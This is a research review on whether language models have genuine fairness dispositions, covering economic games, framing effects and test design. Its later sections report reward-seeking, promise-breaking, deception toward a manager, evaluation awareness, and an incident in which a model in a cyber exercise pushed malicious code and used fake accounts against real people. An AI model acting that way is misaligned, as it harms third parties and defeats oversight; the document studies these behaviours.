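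*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse tendency in four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When allocating goods among people, they put total benefit ahead of fairness unless the prompt explicitly asked for fairness. That priority is not unreasonable, but a model with a general concern for how benefits are divided should show some of that concern unprompted. At least for these models, then, an even split in a dictator game is weak evidence of such a concern.

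### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities made a more general version of this argument in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them based on morally relevant considerations. They use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling performance from competence using only a model's answers.

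They think existing tests are poorly suited to this because language models have seen the standard moral questions and the commentary on them. One remedy is to write new questions that a model can't answer by matching them to familiar ones. Their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Another remedy is to vary many details of the same case, some morally relevant and some not. The verdict on a lie should depend on whether it is part of a surprise party, but not on whether someone tells it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

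A test of fairness therefore needs two parts. The model's division should stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, and it should change when a relevant one does, such as how much each person worked or how much each needs. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 did well on something like the first part. Einwiller and colleagues did not test the second part, which a model that always answers 50 would fail.

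Such checks are rare in the wider literature. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases, which later models may have seen in training, and 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Although 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, none investigated whether the justification was the real basis for the verdict.

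Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that nearly all the papers presented cases with the morally relevant facts already picked out, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. The dictator game is an extreme example because the prompt contains little besides a sum of money and two players, leaving the model hardly anything to notice except the division.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on standard moral cases and on new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. According to MINT Lab's survey, *Language Model Moral Competence*, models generally did better than non-experts on the standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, was much worse at identifying what mattered in the new cases. The survey is not independent of the experiment,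 because Kilov and Lazar worked on both, and the models tested are no longer current.

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and suggests that doubters test one with their own dilemmas. Such dilemmas are at least less likely to be in the training data. But someone who describes a dilemma has usually already selected the facts that matter, so a good answer is still closer to evidence of performance than of competence.

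### People follow cues too

The best reply to this case is that human fairness also depends on cues. Engel's pooled data show that giving varies with anonymity and other factors. Gui and Toubia note that researchers hide their hypotheses from human subjects partly because people adjust their behavior to what they think the researcher wants. People also learn their norms from others, and Niszczota and Antoniou use a formula that explains dictator gifts by such a norm. If learning a norm or reacting to a cue ruled out a fairness disposition, few people would have one.

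People are not perfectly consistent about moral principles either. MINT Lab describes how Nunes and colleagues compared the abstract values that people and models endorsed with their judgments of concrete cases. The endorsed values explained between 17% and 38% of the variation in people's judgments, and between 1% and 10% for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The models were less consistent, but the human figures are too low for consistency to be a pass-or-fail requirement.

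So the cue-following view has to show not only that cues affect the model, but also that the division itself has little or no effect when the cues stay the same. People clearly don't fit that description in the ultimatum game, where they reject fewer offers as their share rises. Some models do. In Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points when rejecting it would have earned 40. The GPT-based agents that paid to punish unfair dividers don't fit so easily, because they punished more as the division became more unfair, although their prompts contained personality profiles.

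Anyone who holds this view also has to name the cue in advance, since with enough freedom they could find a cue to explain any answer. Bin Tareaf ran into this problem with a game where 24 agents, meeting in pairs, had to settle on one of ten names. With five of the models, the agents agreed in all of the first 20 interactions, and Bin Tareaf at first concluded that they were recalling a known experiment. But every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own random order, the agents still settled on a shared name but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50.

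## Does the model respond to the division or to the wording?

A fairness test should vary details that usually have no bearing on who should get what, such as names, units, the order of the options and the story, as well as details that usually matter, such as work, need and existing wealth. Haas and colleagues recommend varying both kinds of detail for moral questions in general.

The table below applies both kinds of change to a $100 dictator game. The middle column gives the answer of a chooser who wants both players to end up equally well off. For example, if the recipient already has $40, a gift of $30 leaves both players with $70.

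| Change to the game | Gift that makes the players equal | Gift from a model that always gives half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| The players have different names | 50 | 50 |
| The sum is 100 liters of water | 50 | 50 |
| The recipient already has $40 | 30 | 50 |
| The dictator already has $40 | 70 | 50 |
| The dictator spent $40 to earn the $100 | 30 | 50 |

A model that always gives half looks perfect if the evaluator changes only names and units, but it is off by 20 whenever the players' money or costs differ. It helps to test both cases where the recipient already has $40 and cases where the dictator does, because a model that gave less whenever the prompt became more complicated might get the first right but would get the second wrong.

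Some relevant changes have no single right answer. If the dictator earned the money, someone who thinks work should be rewarded would give less than half, while a strict egalitarian would still give half. People's behavior does shift in such cases. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes experiments in which participants bid for their roles in an ultimatum game. Proposers paid about twice as much as responders, hardly anyone split the money equally, and offers were close to one third. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which standard of fairness a change tests, and can often predict only the direction of the shift. A model that still gives half when the dictator earned the money, but adjusts when the recipient already has some, may just be applying a different standard from the evaluator's for how work should be rewarded.

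### Same payoffs, different presentation

Several studies from 2026 hold a game's payoffs fixed and vary only its presentation. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, turn the result into a score. Let p be the distribution of a model's choices under one story, q the distribution under another, and m the average of the two. The score is

R = 1 − [D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)] / (2 log 2),

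where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A model that chooses identically under both stories scores 1. A model that always cooperates under one and always defects under the other scores 0.

The data come from an earlier experiment by Lorè and Heydari, with 300 trials per condition. The rates are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts. The table shows how often the models cooperated in two of the four games. In the prisoner's delight, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating gives a player a higher payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does.

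| Model | Dilemma, business story | Dilemma, friends story | Delight, business story | Delight, friends story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

From these rates, the stability score in the prisoner's dilemma is about 0.94 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4. (Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report milder headline scores because they shrink every effect by 30% as a precaution.) But GPT-3.5 also hardly responded to the payoffs, since its cooperation rose by only about 10 points between the two games under either story. GPT-4 cooperated almost every time in both games under the friends story, but under the business story it went from never cooperating to always cooperating, so its choices there depended heavily on the payoffs. The stability score leaves out this difference between the models, which is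 why it ranks GPT-3.5 first. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be stable because it doesn't respond to the game.

Friendship is arguably relevant to how two people should treat each other, so GPT-4's switch isn't clear evidence of cue-following. Changing the format is a cleaner test. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, distinguish changes to the simulated situation from changes to how the prompt presents it, such as writing a character description as prose or as bullet points. In their expanded experiments, reported in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), four fairly recent models each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of themselves. The character was always a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, but Ye and colleagues presented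 it as plain prose, a descriptive list or a table. They also tried neutral, moralized and risk-focused descriptions of the game, and several ways of showing the history of play.

The figures below are the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
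|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the character description | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Format of the history | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose description and 23.0% with the descriptive list. With 30 runs per version, the 95% interval for the difference is 62.0 to 88.3 points. For three of the four models, changing the format of the character description mattered more than moralizing the game.

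The format's effect on a single decision is smaller than these numbers. They are the largest of several differences, and two copies of a model playing each other can magnify a small initial difference, because one defection provokes another. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, compared with 75 when it played itself. The change also affected Claude and Gemini more when they played themselves, but it affected DeepSeek less. To measure how models respond to an unfair offer, an evaluator should therefore give every model the same fixed offers.

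These experiments are good evidence that an evaluator can't assume two prompts with the same content are equivalent, and that a check on one model is weak evidence about another. They don't show whether the models care about how benefits are divided, because none of them involved dividing a sum, and Ye and colleagues told the character in their prompts to pursue its own payoff.

### Four versions of an offer of 20

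An evaluator can test whether a model responds to the division by adapting the controls from the animal experiments, which separated the effect of what a partner received from the effects of the better food in view and the person handing it out. Here the model plays the responder in an ultimatum game and is offered 20 out of 100. This offer leaves room for acceptance to rise or fall. Human responders nearly always accept 40% to 50% of the sum, and Güth and Kocher report that acceptance falls toward zero quite quickly below 20%.

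In all four versions, the prompt mentions a total of 100, accepting gives the responder 20, and rejecting leaves every player with nothing:

- Another player chose the split and keeps 80.
- Nobody gets the 80, which goes back to the organizers.
- A lottery made the split, and another player gets 80.
- The other player also gets 20, and the remaining 60 goes back to the organizers.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting always has a utility of 0. If another player chose to keep 80, a responder with α above 1/3 rejects, as before. The formula has no term for how the split came about, so the prediction is the same if a lottery set it. If the other player also gets 20, there is no gap, so accepting has a utility of 20 and the responder accepts. The responder also accepts if nobody gets the 80. Accepting then has a utility of 20, or 20 − 20β if another player is present with nothing, which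 is still positive because β is below 1.

A responder concerned only with intentions would punish a player who chose to take most of the money, but would have no reason to punish anyone if a lottery set the split. A responder concerned only with the absolute amount compares 20 with some minimum, so it gives the same answer in all four versions. A model that recalls an answer also gives the same one each time, as long as the prompt still looks like the standard game. That answer is probably that people reject low offers, though it might instead be the textbook advice to accept any positive offer.

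| Version | Inequity aversion (α above 1/3) | Concern with intentions | Absolute amount | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another player chose to keep 80 | Reject | Reject | Same answer in every version | Same answer in every version |
| Nobody gets the 80 | Accept | Accept | Same answer in every version | Same answer in every version |
| A lottery gave another player 80 | Reject | Accept | Same answer in every version | Same answer in every version |
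| The other player also gets 20 | Accept | Accept | Same answer in every version | Same answer in every version |

The lottery is the only version that separates inequity aversion from a concern with intentions. The evaluator can offer 40 out of 200 to separate recall from attention to the absolute amount. The share is still 20%, so a recalled answer should not change, but 40 may be above the responder's minimum.

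Real choices are noisy, but the differences should still be easy to see. A responder with α = 0.5 and a precision k of 0.1 (k measures how reliably a chooser picks the better option) rejects 73% of the time when another player gets 80, whether by choice or by lottery. In the other two versions, the same responder rejects 12% of the time, assuming no other player is present when nobody gets the 80. A few dozen repetitions per version would reveal this gap, although the evaluator should spread them over different wordings.

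The versions also differ in ways unrelated to fairness. If nobody gets the 80, the other player may disappear from the story, much as replacing the experimenter with a machine left no person in the room. A better comparison uses a lottery to make the split in both versions and keeps the other player in the story, so that only what happens to the 80 changes. When both players get 20, rejecting destroys 40 instead of 100. A model that dislikes waste would be more willing to reject in that version, while a model averse to inequity would be less willing.

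### How people respond to chance and to computers

People respond to both the division and the intention behind it. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) found that responders accepted unequal offers more often when a random device had generated them than when another participant had. Similarly, in *Money talks*, people rejected 34% of proposals from humans and 18% of those from computers, across offers of 20% and 50%. They also rejected low offers more often when the stakes were small (56%) than when they were large (38%), so the absolute amount matters too.

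The difference does not always appear. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where a proposer also decides the share of a passive third player, people accepted 52% of offers from humans and 53% from computers. When an offer was fair to the responder but unfair to the passive player, the median acceptance rate was 52% for human proposers and 67% for computers, which may be weak evidence of a concern with intentions. An evaluator shouldn't treat a large gap between responses to people and responses to lotteries as the only human pattern.

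Intentions can also matter when a person always makes the offer. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) showed that people reject the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. An offer of 20 looks greedy if the proposer could have offered 50, and almost generous if the only alternative was 0. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the same prediction in both cases, so an evaluator can also test for the effect of intentions by varying the alternative, without a lottery.

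*Social reward and nonsocial reward processing across the adult lifespan* describes a design in which an algorithm replaces the stranger as proposer and its share goes back to the laboratory's funds. This is a useful precedent for the version in which nobody gets the 80, but it changes both who decides and who benefits. An AI proposer is a poor substitute for a lottery. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people consider it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model acting for someone than the same offer from a human, and they suggest that people may see a low offer from a machine as an attempt at exploitation. Dice or shuffled cards are safer because nobody can suspect them of working for the other player.

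### Making a remembered answer unhelpful

Typical prompts make recall easy. Fan and colleagues told their responders that they were in an economic decision-making experiment called the Ultimatum Game, that a proposer had received 100 tokens, and that they could accept or reject the offer. A model given this much information hardly needs to work out who gets what. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises the same concern about a more unusual result. Like people, most models rejected more offers when researchers pushed them toward sadness or disgust, but this may be because the training data describe these effects so well.

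An invented setting can keep the payoffs and change everything else. For instance, two neighbors find a drum holding 85 liters of lamp oil. The drum has two locks, and each neighbor has one key. One proposes to keep 68 liters and give the other 17. If the other refuses to turn the key, the oil spoils. The split matches an offer of 20 out of 100, without the words "proposer" and "offer" or any round numbers. But such stories can easily add new reasons to accept or refuse. If the second neighbor could instead report the find to the harbor office, a model might refuse the 17 liters because reporting seems honest.

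Changing the story does not help if the model recognizes the structure, so the payoffs should be unusual too. Güth and Kocher treat the ultimatum game as one member of a family of games in which players may keep part of the proposed amounts after a rejection. The instructions can stay the same while only the numbers change, which limits how much the wording can suggest. Suppose the proposer keeps a fraction r of the 80 after a rejection, and the responder still gets nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, rejecting now has a utility of −80rα, so the responder rejects when

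α(60 − 80r) > 20, or α > 1 / (3 − 4r) for r below 3/4.

A responder with α = 0.5 should reject if r is below 25% and accept if it is above. At r = 75% or more, no value of α is high enough to make the responder reject. An evaluator could estimate α from ordinary offers and then predict the r at which the model will switch. Recall would be an unlikely explanation for a correct prediction, since textbooks are unlikely to discuss the case of r = 25%. A wrong prediction would be evidence against this formula but not against every kind of concern for fairness, because people sometimes refuse unfair offers even when the proposer keeps everything.

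The most direct control is to use games in which the well-known answer is unfair. In an ultimatum game, suppose the responder already has $60 and the proposer has nothing. Accepting $20 out of $100 leaves both with $80, so a responder who wants equality should accept, while one who remembers that people turn down low offers would refuse. For the dictator game, the evaluator can describe two partners who bring in $100 after one has paid $40 in costs. An even split of the revenue leaves the partner who paid with a profit of $10 and the other with $50. Some people may think only the new money counts, so the prompt should make clear that the earlier money or costs belong to the same joint venture.

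In any unfamiliar setting, an odd choice may also come from misreading the rules. The evaluator can check for this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what each player would end up with under each option. If the model answers incorrectly, its choice is weak evidence for or against a fairness disposition.

### When nobody points out the relevant facts

A model can understand the rules and still overlook a relevant fact. Kilov and colleagues scored the steps of moral reasoning separately: finding the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a conclusion and noticing what information was missing. People recruited online compared pairs of answers, without an answer key. On 12 published cases, none of the six models' answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any step.

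In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and add irrelevant facts around the relevant ones. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Based on the published coefficients, judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 41% of the time, down from 53% on the published cases. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were about 45% and 47%. The other three models did not differ clearly from people. None of the six was significantly worse than people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

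The decline is real but modest, and the human standard was high because Kilov and colleagues compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each case. More importantly, the second set of cases was both new and harder to read, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from unfamiliar material and how much from the loss of hints. New cases with the relevant facts clearly marked would have separated the two.

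Fairness tests contain the same hints. Someone who writes a prompt stating that Alex worked eight hours and Sam two, then requests a division of their pay, has already picked out the fact that matters. Kilov and colleagues list several ways writers do this, including leaving out background detail and using words such as "steal". They also point out that readers expect whatever a text mentions to be relevant. A model may therefore adjust its division because the prompt mentions the hours, not because it has a disposition to weigh hours worked.

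One control is to mention an irrelevant fact just as prominently, for example that Alex cycled eight miles to work and Sam two. A model that also gives Alex more in this case is responding to the numbers rather than to the work. Another control is to bury the hours in a long exchange of messages about the job, among details of deliveries and the weather. If a model adjusts the division only when the hours stand out, it may have a concern for fairness that it fails to apply. The failure matters to anyone who wants to use the model to divide real pay, whether or not the model has that concern.

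### Games that suggest generosity

The list of permitted choices can be a hint, and the best evidence for this comes from experiments with people. In a standard dictator game, the least generous choice is to give nothing. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to allocate. Some dictators could only give, while others could also take money from the recipient. In one version, both players first earned their money by handling mail for 30 minutes.

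| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Fixed preferences over the final amounts can't easily explain this. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator with β above 1/2 gives $2.50 in every version, which leaves both players with $7.50, and one with β below 1/2 ends up with as much money as the rules allow. Adding an option to take should therefore turn people who give nothing into takers without changing what the givers do. Instead, the share of givers fell from 71% to 10%.

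List's explanation is that the permitted choices affect which social norm seems to apply. In the standard game, someone in authority hands the dictator money and asks whether to share it, so giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. When the dictator can also take money from the other player, giving nothing looks restrained. *Dictator game giving* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that an option to take could reverse people's generosity, and concluded that the giving may be an artifact of the experiment. Bardsley allows for another possible reading, that people care about which options are available. For example, dictators may see the option to take as a sign that they are entitled to all the money.

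List's results with people imply that a model's gift of 50 in the standard game is ambiguous even if the model has never seen the game before, because the available choices already suggest giving. Evaluators should include versions that allow taking, but they shouldn't fail a model just for giving less in them, since most people would fail too. The human results also don't show that models respond to the options for the same reason people do. List's experiment is well known, so a model that gives less when it can take may be drawing on his results. A model that gives half in every version is more consistent than people are, but it may just always give half, whatever the situation.

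When both players in List's experiment had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took, and only 28% took anything, so most people had not simply become selfish. Someone who looked only at gifts would have found almost no concern for the recipient. A fairness test for a model should therefore include cases where the considerate choice is to leave the other player's money alone, but a model that habitually splits everything evenly would take some of it.

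## Does fairness survive a cost, or the absence of a judge?

Fair choices often require the chooser to give something up, and people take that into account. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models do the same by comparing 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in third-party punishment. The agents were split equally among GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now old models.

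In each of 60 rounds, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them chose a split between 15:15 and 20:10. An observer had 10 points and could pay a price of 0 to 9 points to wipe out everything the divider had kept.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed about level up to 20:10. The price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when the price was higher. The two models that reason step by step before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price than the other two. The GPT-based agents of Zhou, Wang and colleagues, however, did punish more as a division became more unfair.

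### A rule or a principle

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the most an envious observer should spend on punishment rises gradually, without a jump, as the split becomes more unequal. With α = 1 and β = 0, the observer should spend up to 1.7 points to punish a 15:15 split, 2 points to punish 16:14 and 3.3 points to punish 20:10.

A wish for the two players to earn the same doesn't fit either, because punishing can't narrow the gap between them in this game. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves them with 0 and 14, which widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even at 20:10, the gap stays at 10 points.

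A simple rule, "punish any unequal split", predicts the models' pattern well. A model could have picked up the rule from text about this game, in which observers punish unfair dividers, and apply it whenever the two numbers differ, which would be cue-following. But someone with a strict principle would behave the same way. If they think nobody should take more than their share, they may object to one extra point as firmly as to five and consider the cost of punishing irrelevant. A fairness disposition is supposed to stay stable as that cost changes, and on that criterion the models did better than the people.

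An evaluator can separate the rule from the principle by testing splits that are unequal but not unfair. With 31 points to divide in whole numbers, 16:15 is as even as a split can be. If the divider solved 16 of the 30 problems that earned the points, 16:14 gives both players the same number of points per problem solved. A divider who keeps 14 and gives 16 is generous. A model following a rule against unequal numbers would punish all three dividers, while a model following a principle against taking more than one's share would punish none of them. Liu and colleagues used only splits that were even or favored the divider, so their results fit both explanations.

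Liu and colleagues also asked people and agents to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding. Going by the published coefficients, asking these questions rather than leaving them out roughly doubled the odds of punishing for people and o3-mini, and raised them about 5-fold for DeepSeek-R1 and 11-fold for DeepSeek-V3. They conclude that the models use emotion-like states to decide.

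However, asking how someone feels about a split may itself be the cue, because it suggests there is something to be upset about. Liu and colleagues ran a control in which human participants solved small sums on the same kind of grid, and punishment did not rise. They did not run this control on the models. Whatever the explanation, the questions changed the models' choices while the split and the price stayed the same, so evaluators should be wary of adding questions about feelings to a fairness test.

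### What counts as a cost to a model

Punishment cost people very little in this experiment. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a little over one US cent, yet people still punished less as the price rose. They could keep the money they didn't spend, whereas a model receives no money, only a prompt saying that it has 10 points.

The size of such a number can affect a model even when it should make no difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Every penalty in the game was multiplied by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the game unchanged, since choosing between penalties of 60 and 100 is the same problem as choosing between 6 and 10. Yet cooperation shifted substantially,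 often in opposite directions for different models. At scales where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative.

Multiplying every amount in Fehr and Schmidt's formula by the same factor also leaves the better option unchanged. Noise can still make the rejection rate depend on scale. The responder with α = 0.5 and k = 0.1, who rejects 20 out of 100 about 73% of the time, would reject 2 out of 10 only 52% of the time and 200 out of 1,000 nearly always. But noise alone can't turn a responder who usually rejects into one who usually accepts. An evaluator who varies the price of fairness should therefore repeat the test with every amount multiplied by ten, and be suspicious of any price effect that disappears or reverses.

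Another option is to make the model give up something its training rewarded, such as success at its task. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) came close to this by awarding points for doing a job well. A model could launch a system immediately, earning 100 points if it worked and losing 150 if it failed, or look at safety evidence first. In one set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when there was no deduction for looking. With a 60-point deduction, Claude Opus 4.8 looked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%.

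These points were as imaginary as those in the punishment game, but having to give them up had a large effect, possibly because the points measured success at the assigned job. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of these models are newer and they faced a different decision.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses a test in which a coding agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can finish its work only by breaking the promise. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, which had received no safety training, broke the promise in close to 87% of runs.

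A fairness test could work in the same way. Suppose two coding agents share 100 runs of a slow program, and one of them, the model under test, decides how many each gets. With an even split, it can finish its own task if the task needs 50 runs, but not if it needs 60. A model that takes 60 may just be loyal to its user, so the prompt should state that each user paid for half of the runs, which would make 10 of those 60 the other user's.

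### Choosing not to know

People can act as their own judges because they want to think well of themselves, and a 2007 experiment suggests that this explains much of the fairness in dictator games. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang let dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see these amounts, 74% chose B.

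In another version, a coin flip decided whether to swap the recipient's amounts, which would make A pay the recipient $5 and B only $1. Dictators could find out the result for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. When the amounts had not been swapped, only 37% of dictators chose B.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no such drop. With the amounts in view, A has a utility of 6 − 5β and B has a utility of 5, so a dictator with β above 1/5 chooses B. A dictator who doesn't look has an expected utility of 6 − 3β from A and 5 − 2β from B, and A is better for any β below 1. A dictator with β above 1/5 who looks will choose B if the amounts stayed the same and A if they traded places, for an expected utility of

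½ × 5 + ½ × (6 − β) = 5.5 − β/2.

This is higher than 6 − 3β exactly when β exceeds 1/5. Everyone who would choose B when the amounts are visible should therefore click, and the share choosing B should stay at 74%. Many of these dictators apparently cared less about whether the outcome was fair than about not knowingly choosing an unfair one.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether people had just avoided the extra click or worried about the experimenter. Dictators opened one of two folders, with or without the recipient's amounts, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B still fell from 78% to 22%, though there were only 27 dictators. The effect is usually smaller. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided the information, which reduced altruistic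 choices by 15.6 percentage points.

A model could show the same pattern without having a self-image to protect. If the people who scored its answers in post-training objected more to knowingly unfair choices than to careless ones, training would have rewarded not looking. To test this, an evaluator can put the recipient's amounts in a file that the model may open for free, and compare its choices with those it makes when the amounts are in the prompt. An agent may open every file regardless of its contents, so the evaluator should add a second file, equally easy to open, with irrelevant information such as the recipient's favorite color. A small charge for opening either file would then show whether the model is more willing to pay to see the recipient's amounts than to see the irrelevant information.

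Tafveez's benchmark is the closest existing test, and it found little sign of deliberate ignorance. In some versions, finding a problem obliged the model to fix it, which should have made a model that preferred not to know look less often. When looking was free, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 always looked, even with this duty. o3 went from looking 100% of the time to 40% when the duty came with possible delay or cancellation of the project, but only to 86% when the prompt ruled out cancellation. When looking lost the model 60 points, the duty made GPT-5.5 look more often. Avoiding the loss of points seems to explain the models' behavior better than avoiding knowledge. But the prompt offered "safety evidence" before a risky launch, which resembles a test of conscience, and no recipient stood to lose from the model's gain.

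The recipient can be the one who lacks information. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulated trader that has acted on an illegal tip and must report to a manager. It compares prompts in which the manager already knows about the tip with prompts in which she doesn't, while keeping the payoff neutral. When she didn't know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for a Gemma model and 13 points higher for a Qwen model, though the size of the effect depended on the framing.

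In the dictator game, researchers can keep the recipient from judging the split by hiding the total, so that someone who gets 20 doesn't know it came from 100. Hiding the total should not change how much a model gives if it is disposed to divide fairly, but a model disposed only to look fair can then give less.

### Pleasing the grader

The judge that most influences a model's behavior may be the one that scored its answers during training. A reward-seeking model acts to satisfy whatever seems to be grading it, rather than doing what users or developers want. This roughly parallels social disappointment, in which an animal's refusal depends on the person handing out the food. A reward-seeking model and a fair one give the same answers as long as the grader rewards fairness.

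Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt did not work well, because some models treated it as a trap. One model sided with users and explained that graders would reward it for doing so. The researchers instead trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. These described what the grader and the developers or users wanted, but never how a model behaved.

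They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader rewards some behavior f and the developers want the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy does f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developers don't) − R(developers want f, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it. The researchers also report the gap in log-odds so that behaviors that are already very common or very rare remain comparable.

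In the promise test, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

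Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on versions of an open model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The gaps mostly matched the party each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, whose average gaps slightly favored the grader in three of four tests. The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they show that training can produce reward-seeking but are weaker evidence of how much of it remains in released models.

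The same contrast could test fairness. Suppose a model divides 100 hours of computing time between two research groups, one of which gets twice as many results per hour. An evaluator would train one copy on documents in which the grader rewards even splits and users want the largest total, and another copy on the reverse. The test would not mention graders.

| What drives the choice | Grader rewards even splits, users want the largest total | Grader rewards the largest total, users want even splits |
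|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Even split | Largest total |
| Serving users | Largest total | Even split |
| Fairness disposition | Even split | Even split |
| Habit of splitting evenly | Even split | Even split |

If both copies split evenly, that would count against reward-seeking, but the evaluator would still need cases where an even split is unfair to rule out a habit of splitting evenly. The copies might also match because the documents failed to change their beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times, and in some settings the models rarely recalled what they had learned. An evaluator should therefore put a model known to please its grader through the same procedure and check that a gap appears between its copies. Copies that follow the users are harder to judge. Developers want their products to follow users' wishes, but these copies would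 split evenly only when users wanted them to.

### Telling a model that nobody is watching

An easier way to remove the judge is to tell the model that the situation is real and nobody is checking. This works only if the model believes it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, voiced or internal, that someone is probably testing it, and a sentence in the prompt may do little to reduce this awareness.

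In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

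The institute later replayed the exercise in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

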